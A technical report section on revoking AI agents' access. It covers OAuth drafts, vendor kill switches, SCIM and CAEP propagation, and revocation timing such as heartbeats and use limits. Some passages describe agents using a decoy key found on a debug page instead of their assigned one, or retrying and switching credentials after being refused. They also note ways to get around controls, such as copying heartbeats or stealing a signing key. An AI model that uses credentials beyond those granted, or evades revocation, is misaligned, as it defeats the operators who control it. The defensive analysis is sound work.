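*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) comes closest to the command that Dana's company needs. It defines a request that names an agent and by default revokes all its tokens. The request must include a reason and a limit on how far revocation continues to other agents, where 0 stops at the named agent and −1 sets no limit. The caller can instead suspend the agent for a number of seconds or remove only some of its permissions. The reply lists the affected agents, the number of tokens revoked and any failures, whereas OAuth Token Revocation returns only a response code.

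The draft doesn't define how the server learns which agents received authority from the named one. In its example, a cascade marks every sub-agent as revoked and makes no exception for one that also works for somebody else, as Dana's research sub-agent works for Lee. Retries could also mislead the caller. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the caller will naturally send the request again, and it could then get an error after a successful revocation, because the draft's example error covers an agent that "has already been revoked". OAuth Token Revocation avoids this by returning success for a token that is already invalid.

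The draft expired on 29 October 2026, and no later version appears to have followed. The IETF's record for Chen and Su lists it as an individual submission, like Parecki's. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) continues work on the subject and expires in February 2027, but it analyses what OAuth lacks for agents and is not a proposed standard. An organisation that wants to revoke all of an agent's access at once today has to rely on vendors' own commands.

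### What vendors provide

Okta, an identity provider, offers what it calls a kill switch for AI agents. An administrator manually disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, and then the associated authorization server. Once all three are disabled, the agent can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. As of Okta's mid-2026 documentation, alerts and policy violations couldn't trigger the switch, though automatic triggers were planned. For a faster response, Okta advises customers to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. A customer could script all these steps, though disabling the authorization server would presumably also affect any other agent that gets tokens from it.

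Descope, which manages sign-in for applications and agents, has a single call that ends authorizations and invalidates the consents behind them. The administrator can filter by user and client to revoke one person's grant to one agent, by user and resource to revoke everything that person has granted on one MCP server, or by user alone to revoke access for all of that person's agents on every MCP server. The call returns the number of authorizations it revoked. All the filter combinations that Descope describes include a user, so withdrawing one agent from forty people would take forty calls. These are easy to automate because a separate search function can list the people who use an agent. The call covers only authorizations that Descope manages.

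Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable one agent identity or one blueprint. This blocks new tokens but keeps the agent's record. For blueprints used in several tenants (a tenant is one organisation's own directory in Entra), the command now reads "Disable in all tenants", according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation. A company that publishes a blueprint can therefore stop its customers' agents as well as its own.

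An administrator can also block tokens for all agents in the organisation through Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules. A complete block takes three policies: one for agents using their own identities, one for agents with user accounts, and one that stops people from signing in to agents or having agents act for them. The third is needed because when an agent like Dana's acts on behalf of a signed-in user, the token's subject is the user, so a policy aimed at agent identities doesn't apply. Microsoft recommends running the policies first in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked, and an organisation should do this well before an emergency.

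These controls can miss agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools, because those agents may have ordinary application identities instead of agent identities. Microsoft began automatically moving Copilot Studio agents to agent identities in September 2026. It also warns that if agent identities become unavailable, some of its own products may fall back to ordinary application identities, which lack agent-specific tracking and controls. Switching off the agent identity could then leave the same work running under an identity that is harder to recognise.

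Deleting a blueprint works more slowly than disabling it. Microsoft explains that a background task removes the agents made from a deleted blueprint, possibly hours or days later. An administrator has 30 days to reverse the deletion. Once the background task has run, restoring the blueprint's local representative doesn't bring the agents back, so the administrator has to restore each one separately.

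### Misuse, false alarms and the way back

Anyone who can remove all of an agent's access can also stop the work that depends on it. OAuth Token Revocation treats this as a minor risk because an attacker who has guessed a valid token could do more harm by using it than by revoking it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a command that names a user or an agent, since the caller doesn't need any of the tokens. An attacker with access to such a command could shut down a company's agents knowing only their names.

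Parecki warns that the request gives attackers a new way to deny service, which means deliberately making a system unavailable. The credential for calling it should permit nothing else, and each identity provider should be able to revoke only its own users' tokens. Parecki recommends a signed request that names the exact address it is for and expires after about five minutes. The server must refuse a second copy. These limits also protect the caller, because a dishonest application could offer a revocation address just to collect user identifiers and callers' credentials. Chen and Su's command could do more damage because it can pass from agent to agent without limit, but their security section contains only "TBD".

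Different people can hold the rights to stop and restart an agent. In Entra, an agent's sponsor can disable it but needs an owner or administrator to enable it again. This makes sense because an unnecessary stop usually means some lost work, while a mistaken restart could give access back to an attacker. The power to disable a blueprint in every organisation requires more caution, because one person's mistake could stop agents at companies that had no part in the decision.

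Automatic triggers avoid the wait for a person, but they also act on false alarms. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a test service that planted a fake key where an attacker would look for a real one. If a client used the key, the service suspended that client for 15 minutes. In a related test, a login to a decoy system triggered the suspension. The attacker's first refused request came within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

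In another run, a legitimate agent set off the trap. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the fake one on a debugging page, used that instead, and lost its access. An agent may try any credential that looks useful for its task, whereas traps of this kind assume that honest users have no reason to touch the bait. This was a single run with a small model, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but it is a good reason not to delete an agent because of one alert. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse. Microsoft's risk detection for agents, which looks for signs such as unusual sign-ins, leaves the choice to an administrator, who can dismiss the alert or disable the agent.

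*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes the response reversible by giving each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. An agent can lose all its access while its records remain available to investigators. A suspension with a timer, such as Ghifiardi's or the one in Chen and Su's draft, limits how long a false alarm can block an agent. But when the time runs out, the agent gets its access back even if nobody has looked into the alert. A timer is reasonable for a weak signal, but if there is good evidence of an attack, the suspension should last until a person lifts it.

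The four designs also differ in how easily an operator can undo them. An administrator can re-enable an identity or tell a broker to accept the agent's tickets again, and the agent carries on with its existing credentials. Cancelled refresh tokens can't be restored, so after a false alarm Dana would have to approve each connection again. Raising a version number has a similar effect, because the agent needs new credentials for everything. For an unconfirmed alert, an operator can block the identity or the broker and leave the refresh tokens and keys alone until someone has investigated. If a thief may already have copied the credentials, the operator should cancel them immediately and accept the work of replacing them, because a stolen API key works from any computer, whatever the state of the agent's identity.

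## How does a change to a person's account reach their agents?

When Dana leaves the company, it usually records the date in a personnel system first. But her agent's access depends on the identity provider, the mail provider and the customer database. For the agent to lose access when she does, the change has to pass through all three, and a different party has to act at each step.

| Step | Message | Who must act | If nobody does |
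|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel system to identity provider | Dana's last day of work | The identity provider disables her account | She and her agent keep all their access |
| Identity provider to each application | A request to deactivate her user record | The application updates the record | She stays an active user there |
| Identity provider to each application | A signed notice that her sessions have ended | The application closes them | Open sessions last until they expire |
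| Inside each application | No standard message | The application ends the grants she made | Her agent keeps getting new tokens |
| Application to agent | A refused request | The agent's software stops the work | The agent retries, or tries another credential |

Nobody tells the agent that Dana has left. Its refresh request fails with an error code that doesn't give the reason, so software that treats the error as temporary will keep trying. The agent may also look for another way to finish its task, such as using the API key in its configuration file, which none of these messages cancels.

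### The personnel record and the identity provider

Microsoft's Entra can start the process from an employee's leaving date. According to Microsoft, the standard workflow for the last day of work disables the account and removes the user from all groups. Another workflow deletes the account seven days later. For a sudden dismissal, an administrator manually starts a separate workflow that deletes the account immediately. If the personnel department enters the date late, every later step is delayed.

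A change of job requires more decisions, because the standard workflow removes the user only from "selected" groups, and someone has to select them. If Dana moves to marketing and nobody selects the group that gives her access to the customer database, she and her agent both keep that access.

Microsoft's *Configure the arguments for built-in Lifecycle Workflows tasks* also lists a task that revokes all of a user's refresh tokens. None of the standard workflows includes it, so an organization has to add it. This matters more when someone changes jobs than when someone leaves, because a leaver's account is disabled and Entra won't issue new tokens to it. The task revokes only tokens that Entra issued, so it doesn't affect a refresh token that Dana's agent got from the customer database's own authorization server.

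### What SCIM changes in an application

Identity providers commonly pass account changes on through SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management. Each application stores the user records it receives, along with each user's groups and roles. When Dana leaves, the request looks like this in simplified form:

```
PATCH /Users/4412
{ "op": "replace", "path": "active", "value": false }
```

If she only changes jobs, the identity provider can remove her from a group in the application instead. It can do neither in an application that isn't connected to SCIM. Babu warns that even among connected applications, some vendors act on these changes within minutes and others nightly, and bugs leave some sessions open. Babu gives no figures for how common each problem is.

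Deactivating or deleting Dana's user record need not delete the grants she made, because an application can store the two separately:

```
users    4412   dana@example.com   active: false
grants   88     user: 4412         client: dana-agent   status: valid
```

The SCIM request changes the first line. When the agent next asks for an access token, the application's authorization server looks up the refresh token and finds grant 88. If the server checks only the second line, it issues the access token, even if the first line has been deleted. This would explain how the laid-off engineer in Babu's example could reconnect.

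An application can prevent this by ending a user's grants when it deactivates the user, or by checking the user's status at every refresh. A company can't tell from the reply to a SCIM request whether the application does either, since a success code confirms only the change to the user record. The company can find out by connecting an agent to a test account, deactivating the account through SCIM and checking whether the agent can still refresh its token. Parecki's lapsed proposal for Global Token Revocation would have let the identity provider directly request that the application revoke the user's tokens.

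### SCIM records for agents

SCIM's core standard defines records for users and groups but not for agents. Abbey and Cohen (2025), in *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension*, proposed adding agents, but their draft lapsed in April 2026. A newer draft, by Wahl, Zollner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)*, would give Dana's agent a record like this one:

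```
{
  "id": "95cfaafb",
  "displayName": "Dana's sales agent",
  "agentUserName": "dana-agent",
  "active": true,
  "owners": [ { "value": "4412", "displayName": "Dana" } ]
}
```

The company could then deactivate the agent in every connected application, just as it deactivates a person, and use the "owners" field to find Dana's agents when she leaves. But the field may be empty, and the draft has no rule for what happens to an agent when its owner's account closes. Ownership also doesn't establish whose permissions the agent uses, since the owner can be a group or another agent. Wahl and colleagues leave the exact meaning of "active" to each application, so setting "active" to false doesn't necessarily cancel the agent's tokens. Their draft expires on 7 December 2026 unless they renew it.

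*SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) builds on that draft and sets rules for agents' tokens. An application should revoke or suspend a suspended agent's tokens. It must revoke them if the agent is "quarantined" (frozen for a security investigation) or "archived" (permanently retired). It must also refuse to reactivate an archived agent, so rehiring Dana wouldn't bring back an agent that the company archived when she left.

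The extension also lets a company give an agent an end date, after which applications should issue it no new tokens. This suits an agent working for a contractor whose last day is known. But under Kushwaha's draft, too, an owner's departure doesn't automatically change the agent's state, so the company still needs its own rule for that. The draft also leaves delegation to other standards. Both drafts are individual proposals, not adopted standards.

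### Shared signals

Kushwaha considers SCIM too slow for notifying other systems of a change as it happens, and recommends the Shared Signals Framework instead. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, published the framework's final version in September 2025. Tulshibagwale (2025) writes in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* that the work took tens of companies more than six years.

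The framework calls the sender of an event a transmitter and the recipient a receiver. Dana's identity provider would be the transmitter, and the mail provider and customer database would be receivers. Each receiver first arranges with the transmitter which events it will receive, about whom, and how they will arrive. The transmitter signs every event, so the receiver can verify that it came from the transmitter and that nobody has altered it.

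With push delivery, the transmitter sends each event to the receiver's web address and waits for an acknowledgement. With poll delivery, the receiver requests any waiting events and acknowledges those it has received. Polling is convenient for a receiver that doesn't accept incoming connections, but if it stops polling, it won't receive the event reporting Dana's departure. Under either method, an acknowledgement confirms only that the event arrived, so Dana may still have access.

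The framework carries events, and separate profiles define what they mean. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, usually shortened to CAEP, define an event called "session-revoked". Adapted to Dana and with shortened addresses, it looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "idp.example.com",
  "jti": "24c63fb5",
  "iat": 1615305159,
  "aud": "customers.example.com",
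  "txn": "8675309",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": { "format": "email", "email": "dana@example.com" },
    "tenant": { "format": "opaque", "id": "123456789" }
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "admin",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Employment ended" },
      "event_timestamp": 1615304991
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The transmitter that issued the event |
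| jti | A unique identifier, which helps the receiver recognise a duplicate |
| iat | When the transmitter issued the event, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| aud | The intended receiver |
| txn | An identifier that links events with the same underlying cause |
| sub_id | Whose sessions have ended: here, Dana's in her company's tenant |
| events | The type of event, followed by its details |
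| initiating_entity | Who or what caused the change, such as an administrator or an automatic policy |
| reason_admin | An explanation for administrators; "reason_user" can hold one for the user |
| event_timestamp | When the revocation took place |

The two times can differ. In the specification's example, whose values appear above, the transmitter issued the event 168 seconds after the revocation. The subject determines which sessions the event covers. Here it has no session identifier, so the event applies to every session that matches both Dana and her company. Including an identifier would limit the event to that session.

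What counts as a session is less clear for an agent. The mail provider could close the sessions in Dana's browser but treat her agent's refresh token as a separate grant and leave it in place. Before relying on these events, a company should ask each vendor whether a session-revoked event for a person also ends the grants that person made. CAEP covers "robotic users" as well as human ones, so a transmitter could send an event about the agent itself if the agent has its own identity at the receiver.

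### Events for a reduced role

A session-revoked event doesn't suit Dana's move to marketing, because she still needs her mail, and ending her session at the customer database doesn't change what she may do when she signs in again. CAEP's "token-claims-change" event can express a reduced role. It identifies a token and lists new values for its claims, which are the facts stated in the token. In one of the specification's examples, a user's role becomes "ro-admin", presumably a read-only administrator.

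The customer database needs information about what the new role permits and a way to connect the event to the agent. The specification's examples identify the token or assertion from a person's sign-in, but Dana's agent uses an access token that the database's own authorization server issued later. Unless the database has recorded that the agent's grant came from Dana, it can reduce her access without reducing the agent's.

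Support for this event may also vary between products. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets the minimum that products must support to count as compatible. Its use cases cover ended sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet company rules, but not changed claims. A product can therefore conform to the profile without handling the event that Dana's move requires.

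Other CAEP events might lead an application to reduce access without closing the account, such as those sent when a user's risk level rises to "high" or the user signs in with a weaker method. These events don't contain a new role. For an ordinary job change, updating Dana's groups through SCIM may be the only method an application supports.

Applications can also send events to the identity provider. An application can report each new session with a "session-established" event, and the identity provider can build a list of these sessions. If applications reported agents' sessions this way, a company would have a better idea of where to look when Dana leaves.

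### Checking the person's permissions at each request

Both SCIM and shared signals leave each application with its own copy of Dana's status, which goes out of date if a message fails to arrive. An application can instead look up her permissions whenever the agent makes a request. The customer database would validate the agent's token, find Dana as the token's subject, and check that her account is active and that she may still read customer records. Ibrahim and Li's model of delegated access works this way.

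Commercial systems often make this check less frequently. One example is IAM Identity Center, which signs a company's staff in to Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center* says the service checks a user's current group membership when they try to start a new session. If Dana is removed from the group that gave her access to an application, she can't open a new session there, but an existing session typically lasts until its next refresh, which happens within 30 minutes. A session that gives her direct access to an AWS account continues until its own time limit, which can be 12 hours.

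According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Entra checks the signed-in user when an agent exchanges a token to act for that person. A change to that person's account can therefore stop the next exchange.

Checking a person's account at every request works only if the directory being checked is up to date. If a company keeps its accounts with an outside identity provider, a change reaches AWS only after that provider has synchronised it. The company still depends on that update arriving, though one update can change a directory that many applications use. An outside mail provider usually has no access to that directory, so checks at every request are most practical for services that the company runs itself, or for a broker that handles requests to other services.

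### Enterprise-managed authorization and ID-JAG

A newer approach, MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, puts the identity provider in charge of each connection from the start. Normally, Dana approves every MCP server her agent uses. With the extension, her company's IT or security team decides centrally which servers she can reach, according to Model Context Protocol documentation. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports that the extension is now stable and that users sign in once to reach all approved servers.

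The extension uses the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, which the IETF's OAuth working group is developing. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, design it for services that already trust the company's identity provider for sign-in. For Dana's agent, it works as follows:

1. Dana signs in through the identity provider, and the agent's software receives a signed statement of who she is, called an identity assertion.
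2. The software sends the assertion to the identity provider and asks for access to the customer database. If company policy allows it, the identity provider returns an ID-JAG addressed to the database's authorization server.
3. The software gives the ID-JAG to that server and receives an access token.
4. The agent uses the access token to query the database.

The identity provider can refuse the second step after Dana leaves, or if she moves to marketing and the policy no longer allows her to use the database. The Agentic AI Foundation presents the extension as a way to apply access rules when people transfer, are promoted or leave.

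The agent has to return to the identity provider because the database's server should not give it a refresh token in the third step. McGuinness's *Add Token Exchange support for refresh token instead of id token* describes how, in an earlier version of the draft, the agent's software used a refresh token from the identity provider to renew Dana's identity assertion, then requested a new ID-JAG. Having to return to the identity provider removes the route that Babu's engineer used, but a database server that issued a refresh token anyway would reopen it.

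But none of the four steps revokes an access token that the database's server has already issued. The token works until it expires, unless the server receives notice of Dana's departure another way, such as through a CAEP event, and can act on it. The company also has to find and remove the API key on Dana's machine and any grants she approved before the company adopted the extension.

### When an agent's sponsor leaves in Entra

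If Dana only sponsored an agent that has its own permissions, disabling her account doesn't change what the agent can do, but someone else has to take responsibility for it.

Microsoft calls the transfer to the sponsor's manager automatic, but its workflow documentation lists it as a task in two templates, one for sponsors who leave and one for sponsors who change roles. These templates require a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, and the task works only if the sponsor has a manager on record. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so a company should try the transfer with test accounts, including one for a user without a manager.

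An agent depends less on one person if its sponsor is a group. Microsoft allows this for Microsoft 365 groups and for groups whose membership Entra updates by rule, and gives every member the rights of a sponsor. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor when someone creates an agent identity, but technical owners are optional. If an agent has no owner, a manager who inherits it and disables it by mistake may have to ask an administrator to restore it.

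Microsoft is also previewing policies that can require a minimum number of sponsors for an agent and prompt them periodically to confirm that it is still needed. Another preview policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. The inactivity policy wouldn't catch an agent that kept running a nightly report after its sponsor left, because that agent would never be inactive.

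### AWS jobs that continue after sign-out

AWS (2025) introduced "user background sessions" for SageMaker Studio, a service for building machine-learning models, so that a data scientist can start a long-running job and sign out while it continues. The job keeps running with access based on the person's identity and directory groups. These jobs don't have to involve an AI agent, but they raise the same problem as an agent that keeps working while the person it acts for is away.

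A background session lasts seven days by default, and an administrator can set a limit from 15 minutes to 90 days. According to AWS's *User background sessions*, the job continues even if the user turns off their computer or their sign-in session expires. A person has to start the job by hand, so Dana couldn't use this feature for a nightly job. Administrators can turn the feature off or shorten the limit, but neither change affects sessions already running.

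AWS's documentation is less clear about what happens when someone leaves the company than when they sign out. Its tables show what happens to ordinary application sessions and AWS account sessions after an administrator disables or deletes a user, but they omit background sessions and the extended sessions of Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool. Kiro's extended sessions can last 90 days and are independent of other session types. A company shouldn't assume that disabling Dana's account ends either background sessions or Kiro's extended sessions.

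An administrator can find and end a user's background sessions, as AWS's *View and end active sessions for your workforce users* explains. Doing so doesn't end sessions that give direct access to AWS accounts. If Dana used SageMaker Studio, her company should find and end her background sessions before deleting her user record, because the console lists active sessions on the user's page.

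## How quickly does revocation take effect?

Revocation takes effect when services stop accepting an agent's existing credentials, which can be seconds or hours after someone gives the command. Suppose the customer database's authorization server issues Dana's agent a one-hour token at 11:59, and her company disables her account at noon. The token still lists permission to read customer records, because disabling the account doesn't change tokens already issued. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) describes every token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the server issued it.

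If the token is self-contained, the service keeps accepting it after access is revoked, because the service doesn't check back with the issuer. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), an analysis by the security company ERNW, calls this the "revocation gap". A designer therefore has to limit how long or how many times a service can rely on an old token.

### Calls after revocation

The exposure window is the time between the decision to revoke and the last moment at which the old access can still work. If an agent makes *v* calls a second and the window lasts *W* seconds, the number of calls *N* after revocation has an upper bound:

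N ≤ v × W

If the server issues a one-hour token just before the revocation, Dana's agent can make up to 36,000 calls with it at 10 calls a second. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is 18,000. A person who clicks once every ten seconds could make 360 calls in a full hour, so a delay that companies tolerate for staff can be too long for agents.

Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel requests it has already submitted, so the bound doesn't cover them. The bound also leaves out the time it takes someone to notice a problem. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) adds this time to the bound to get the total exposure. If the company takes 20 minutes to notice that an attacker controls Dana's agent, the agent has already made 12,000 calls. Shortening the window from 40 seconds to 5 then prevents only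 350 more.

The table applies the bound to Dana's agent and one service. The settings are examples.

| Method | Exposure window | Calls after revocation | Load per hour | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 36,000 | 1 renewal | Access lasts until the token expires |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 3,000 | 12 renewals | Access lasts until the token expires |
| Lookup at every call | A fraction of a second | A few | 36,000 lookups | The service must allow or refuse without an answer |
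| Lookup, with each answer kept for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 | 120 lookups | The same, once the last answer is 30 seconds old |
| Status list, replaced every minute | 1 to 2 minutes | 600 to 1,200 | 60 downloads, which cover all agents | Access can last until the list expires |
| Pushed notice that takes 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 9,000 | Nothing until a change | Access lasts until the token expires |
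| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 400 | 360 heartbeats | Access ends within 40 seconds |
| Limit of 50 uses | 5 seconds at this speed | 50 per permission | 720 renewals | Access ends after at most 50 more calls |

### Waiting for tokens to expire

The simplest method is to stop issuing tokens and wait for the old ones to expire. Some products do this when an administrator "revokes" an agent. Redpanda's *rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens* (2026) documents a command that cancels every refresh token its AI gateway has issued to an application. Access tokens may keep working until they expire, which Redpanda says typically takes minutes.

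GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes permanent revocation as a "kill switch", but revocation blocks only new delegations. The agent's existing tokens are self-contained and stay valid until they expire, so GDP Labs recommends short token lifetimes. Suspending an agent also leaves its existing tokens valid, so neither command stops an agent that is deleting files with a token it already has.

In contrast, Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* states that after an administrator revokes an application, its tokens stop working "at the next validation". Elastic doesn't give the time between validations. A customer who needs a figure could revoke a test application while it makes steady calls and note when the last call succeeds. Elastic also warns that removing a user from the identity provider doesn't revoke that user's connections. If nobody revokes Dana's connections by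 hand when she leaves, the exposure window has no definite end.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the window in proportion but require more renewals. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five minutes as an option and points out that renewals slow down transactions. More frequent renewals also make agents more dependent on the authorization server. If that server is down for ten minutes, about one in six agents with one-hour tokens will need to renew during the outage and fail, as will every agent with five-minute tokens.

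Some platforms don't allow very short credential lifetimes. The prototype in *Sovereign Execution Broker* requests 60-second tokens from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, but temporary AWS credentials last at least 900 seconds. An agent as fast as Dana's could make 9,000 calls in that time. The prototype reduces this risk by restricting what each credential permits and sending changes through its own proxy.

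### Looking up the current state

If the service checks the token with the authorization server at every call, revocation takes effect almost at once. But a thousand agents like Dana's would generate 10,000 lookups a second. Delegation can add more lookups, because a service may have to check each parent token in the chain, and the delay then grows with the chain's length.

Keeping each answer for 30 seconds cuts the number of lookups by a factor of 300, but a revoked token can then work for another 30 seconds. Richer leaves the length of time to each system's designers, who should consider how sensitive the data is and how likely a revocation is. Highly sensitive systems can turn caching off. A service must not keep an answer past the token's own expiry time.

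A status list lets a service check many tokens with one download. In Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, each token contains the address of a list and a position in it. In simplified form:

```
In the token:
"status_list": { "uri": "customers.example.com/lists/1", "idx": 4 }

In the list:
position   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
status     0  0  1  0  1  0  0  0
```

A 1 at position 4 in the list means that the token assigned to that position is no longer valid. At one bit per token, a list for a million tokens is 125 kilobytes before compression. The authorization server signs the list, so another company can distribute it without being able to alter it. Unlike a lookup, the list doesn't reveal to the server which token a service is checking. The IETF has approved the specification, and its editors are preparing it for publication.

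How long a service may use a list depends on two values. "ttl" indicates how soon a new version may be available, and "exp" sets the time after which the service must not rely on the list. Suppose the server publishes a new list every minute and sets "ttl" to 60 seconds. A service that downloads a list just before the server replaces it, and keeps it for a full minute, may miss a revocation for almost two minutes. Looker and colleagues recommend counting "ttl" from the download because this spreads out requests. For critical uses, a service can count from the time the server issued the list, which reduces the maximum delay to about one minute.

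A status list is useful only if services refresh it more often than the tokens expire. One example in the specification has a "ttl" of 12 hours. That might suit a credential that lasts for years, but Dana's access token would usually expire before the service downloaded the next list.

Looking up a single version number for all grants takes even less work. The prototype in *Sovereign Execution Broker* requests the current number every five seconds. After a change, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to refuse outdated requests. Dana's agent could make at most 52 more calls in that time.

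### Pushed notices

Services that receive pushed notices, such as the CAEP events that identity providers send, don't need to keep checking whether access has been revoked. Without these notices, deleting a user's account may not take effect for up to an hour in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for software teams, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for that product. With them, Microsoft aims for a response in near real time, but its general page of the same title allows for delays of up to 15 minutes while an event reaches the service.

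Delays measured in a laboratory can be far shorter. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), 95% of new version numbers reached the brokers that enforce them within 12.4 milliseconds. All the components ran on one workstation, so the figure includes almost none of the network delay that a company would have between its identity provider and an outside service.

Microsoft gives tokens a longer life when a session supports pushed notices. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that they can last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, and warns that this isn't necessarily an improvement. Microsoft reasons that a token's lifetime matters less because events now end access. This depends on the service receiving notice of those events. If a notice never arrived, an agent with a 28-hour token could make about a million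 calls at 10 a second before it expired.

### Proof that the parent is still authorised

In Deochake's design, a missing message causes an agent to lose access instead of keeping it. The agent has to keep showing recent proof that its parent is still running, and loses access when the proof gets too old. For example, if Dana's agent is the parent and the research sub-agent is the child, the customer database admits the child only if it shows recent proof that Dana's agent is still running.

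1. The parent has an identity key, a second key for signing heartbeats, and a third from which it derives its children's private keys. It gives the child a credential containing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's name. The database stores that public key in advance.
2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current 10-second interval, and sends it to its children.
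3. When the child wants access, the database sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The database checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the hash matches this parent and this child, and that the child's own signature is valid.

The database needs only the stored key and its own clock for these checks. If an operator shuts down Dana's agent, the heartbeats stop, and the sub-agent soon has nothing recent to show. The operator doesn't have to reach the sub-agent or the database. The bound on the exposure window is

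W ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

Wmax is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the database's. Deochake recommends 30 seconds for Wmax and 10 for Δh, so the window is about 40 seconds if the clocks agree. The window is one interval longer than Wmax because the database counts whole intervals. It accepts a heartbeat from interval 0 until interval 3 ends, 40 seconds after interval 0 began. At 10 calls a second, Dana's sub-agent could make about 400 calls in that time.

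Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which is the ratio of 3,600 seconds to 40, so it applies to one-hour tokens that nobody checks again. Compared with five-minute tokens, the improvement is 7.5-fold. A broker that requests a version number every five seconds revokes access faster than the heartbeats do, as long as its connection works.

In one test, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini kept making calls after their parent stopped. With OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds before the service refused further calls. The agents made about four calls a second in both runs, so they made fewer calls with heartbeats only because they had less time.

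Another test had 49 agents in four levels. After the experimenter stopped the top agent, the service refused the other 48 within 16.0 seconds, under the bound of 20. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated bound of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass, but an organisation should allow some margin beyond the formula.

Deochake also told an agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. The agent did so, but the service refused all 10 attempts. The reported total of zero successful calls covers only the period after the window closed, so access didn't necessarily end the moment the parent stopped.

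The design fails if someone steals the parent's heartbeat signing key. The thief can produce new heartbeats indefinitely, and every service that stores the matching public key will accept them from the children. Only a message telling those services to stop trusting the key can end this, so revocation again depends on the network. Deochake proposes keeping the signing key in a secure enclave, protected hardware that software can't extract it from. The design also lets ordinary tokens last 24 hours because stopping the heartbeats is supposed to end access much sooner, so a stolen key makes that long lifetime a risk.

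Removing one child is harder than the paper suggests. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that child and keep sending them to the others. But every child receives the same heartbeat, and none of the four checks depends on how a child got it, so the removed child could keep its access by getting a copy from another child.

Clock errors affect the window too. If the database's clock runs 30 seconds behind, the window grows to 70 seconds. A clock that runs ahead makes heartbeats look older than they are, so the database may refuse agents that still have permission.

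The extra load is small. Each heartbeat is about 168 bytes, and a full check took 0.156 milliseconds in the faster of Deochake's two implementations. The greater difficulty, as with version numbers, is adding the check to each service.

### A limit on the number of uses

Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, compares revoking agents' access to a problem in computer hardware. Each processor keeps copies of recently used data in its own cache, because reading from main memory takes longer. When one processor changes a value, the others can read outdated copies until the hardware marks them invalid. The authorization server's record corresponds to main memory, each agent's credential to a cached copy, and a revocation to a change that every copy has to reflect.

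MESI, a standard method for keeping caches consistent, gives each copy one of four states, and Parakhin finds a counterpart for each:

| State of the cached copy | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Modified | The agent may delegate its permission |
| Exclusive | The agent is the only one with the credential |
| Shared | Several agents have the same permission |
| Invalid | The agent's permission is revoked |

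Hardware designers also describe intermediate states, in which a processor has sent an instruction to discard a copy but has not yet received confirmation. Parakhin argues that most unauthorised calls happen during this interval, so a model that treats revocation as instantaneous underestimates them. The comparison is inexact because credentials, unlike copies in a MESI cache, can expire or run out of uses.

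Under Parakhin's use limit, a credential works for *n* calls, after which the agent must get a new one from the authorization server. If the agent has made *k* of those calls when someone revokes its permission, it can make at most *n* − *k* more, however fast it is. Some graphics processors similarly work on local copies and synchronise only at set points.

Parakhin simulated this and three other strategies with one agent making 100 calls per tick. A tick is one step of the simulation and has no fixed length in seconds. The authorization server revoked the permission at the start.

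| Strategy | Upper bound on unauthorised calls | Setting | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential with a time limit | v × lifetime | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Check at intervals | v × (network delay + interval) | 23 ticks between checks | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice | v × network delay | 5 ticks | 500 |
| Use limit | n | 50 uses | 50 |

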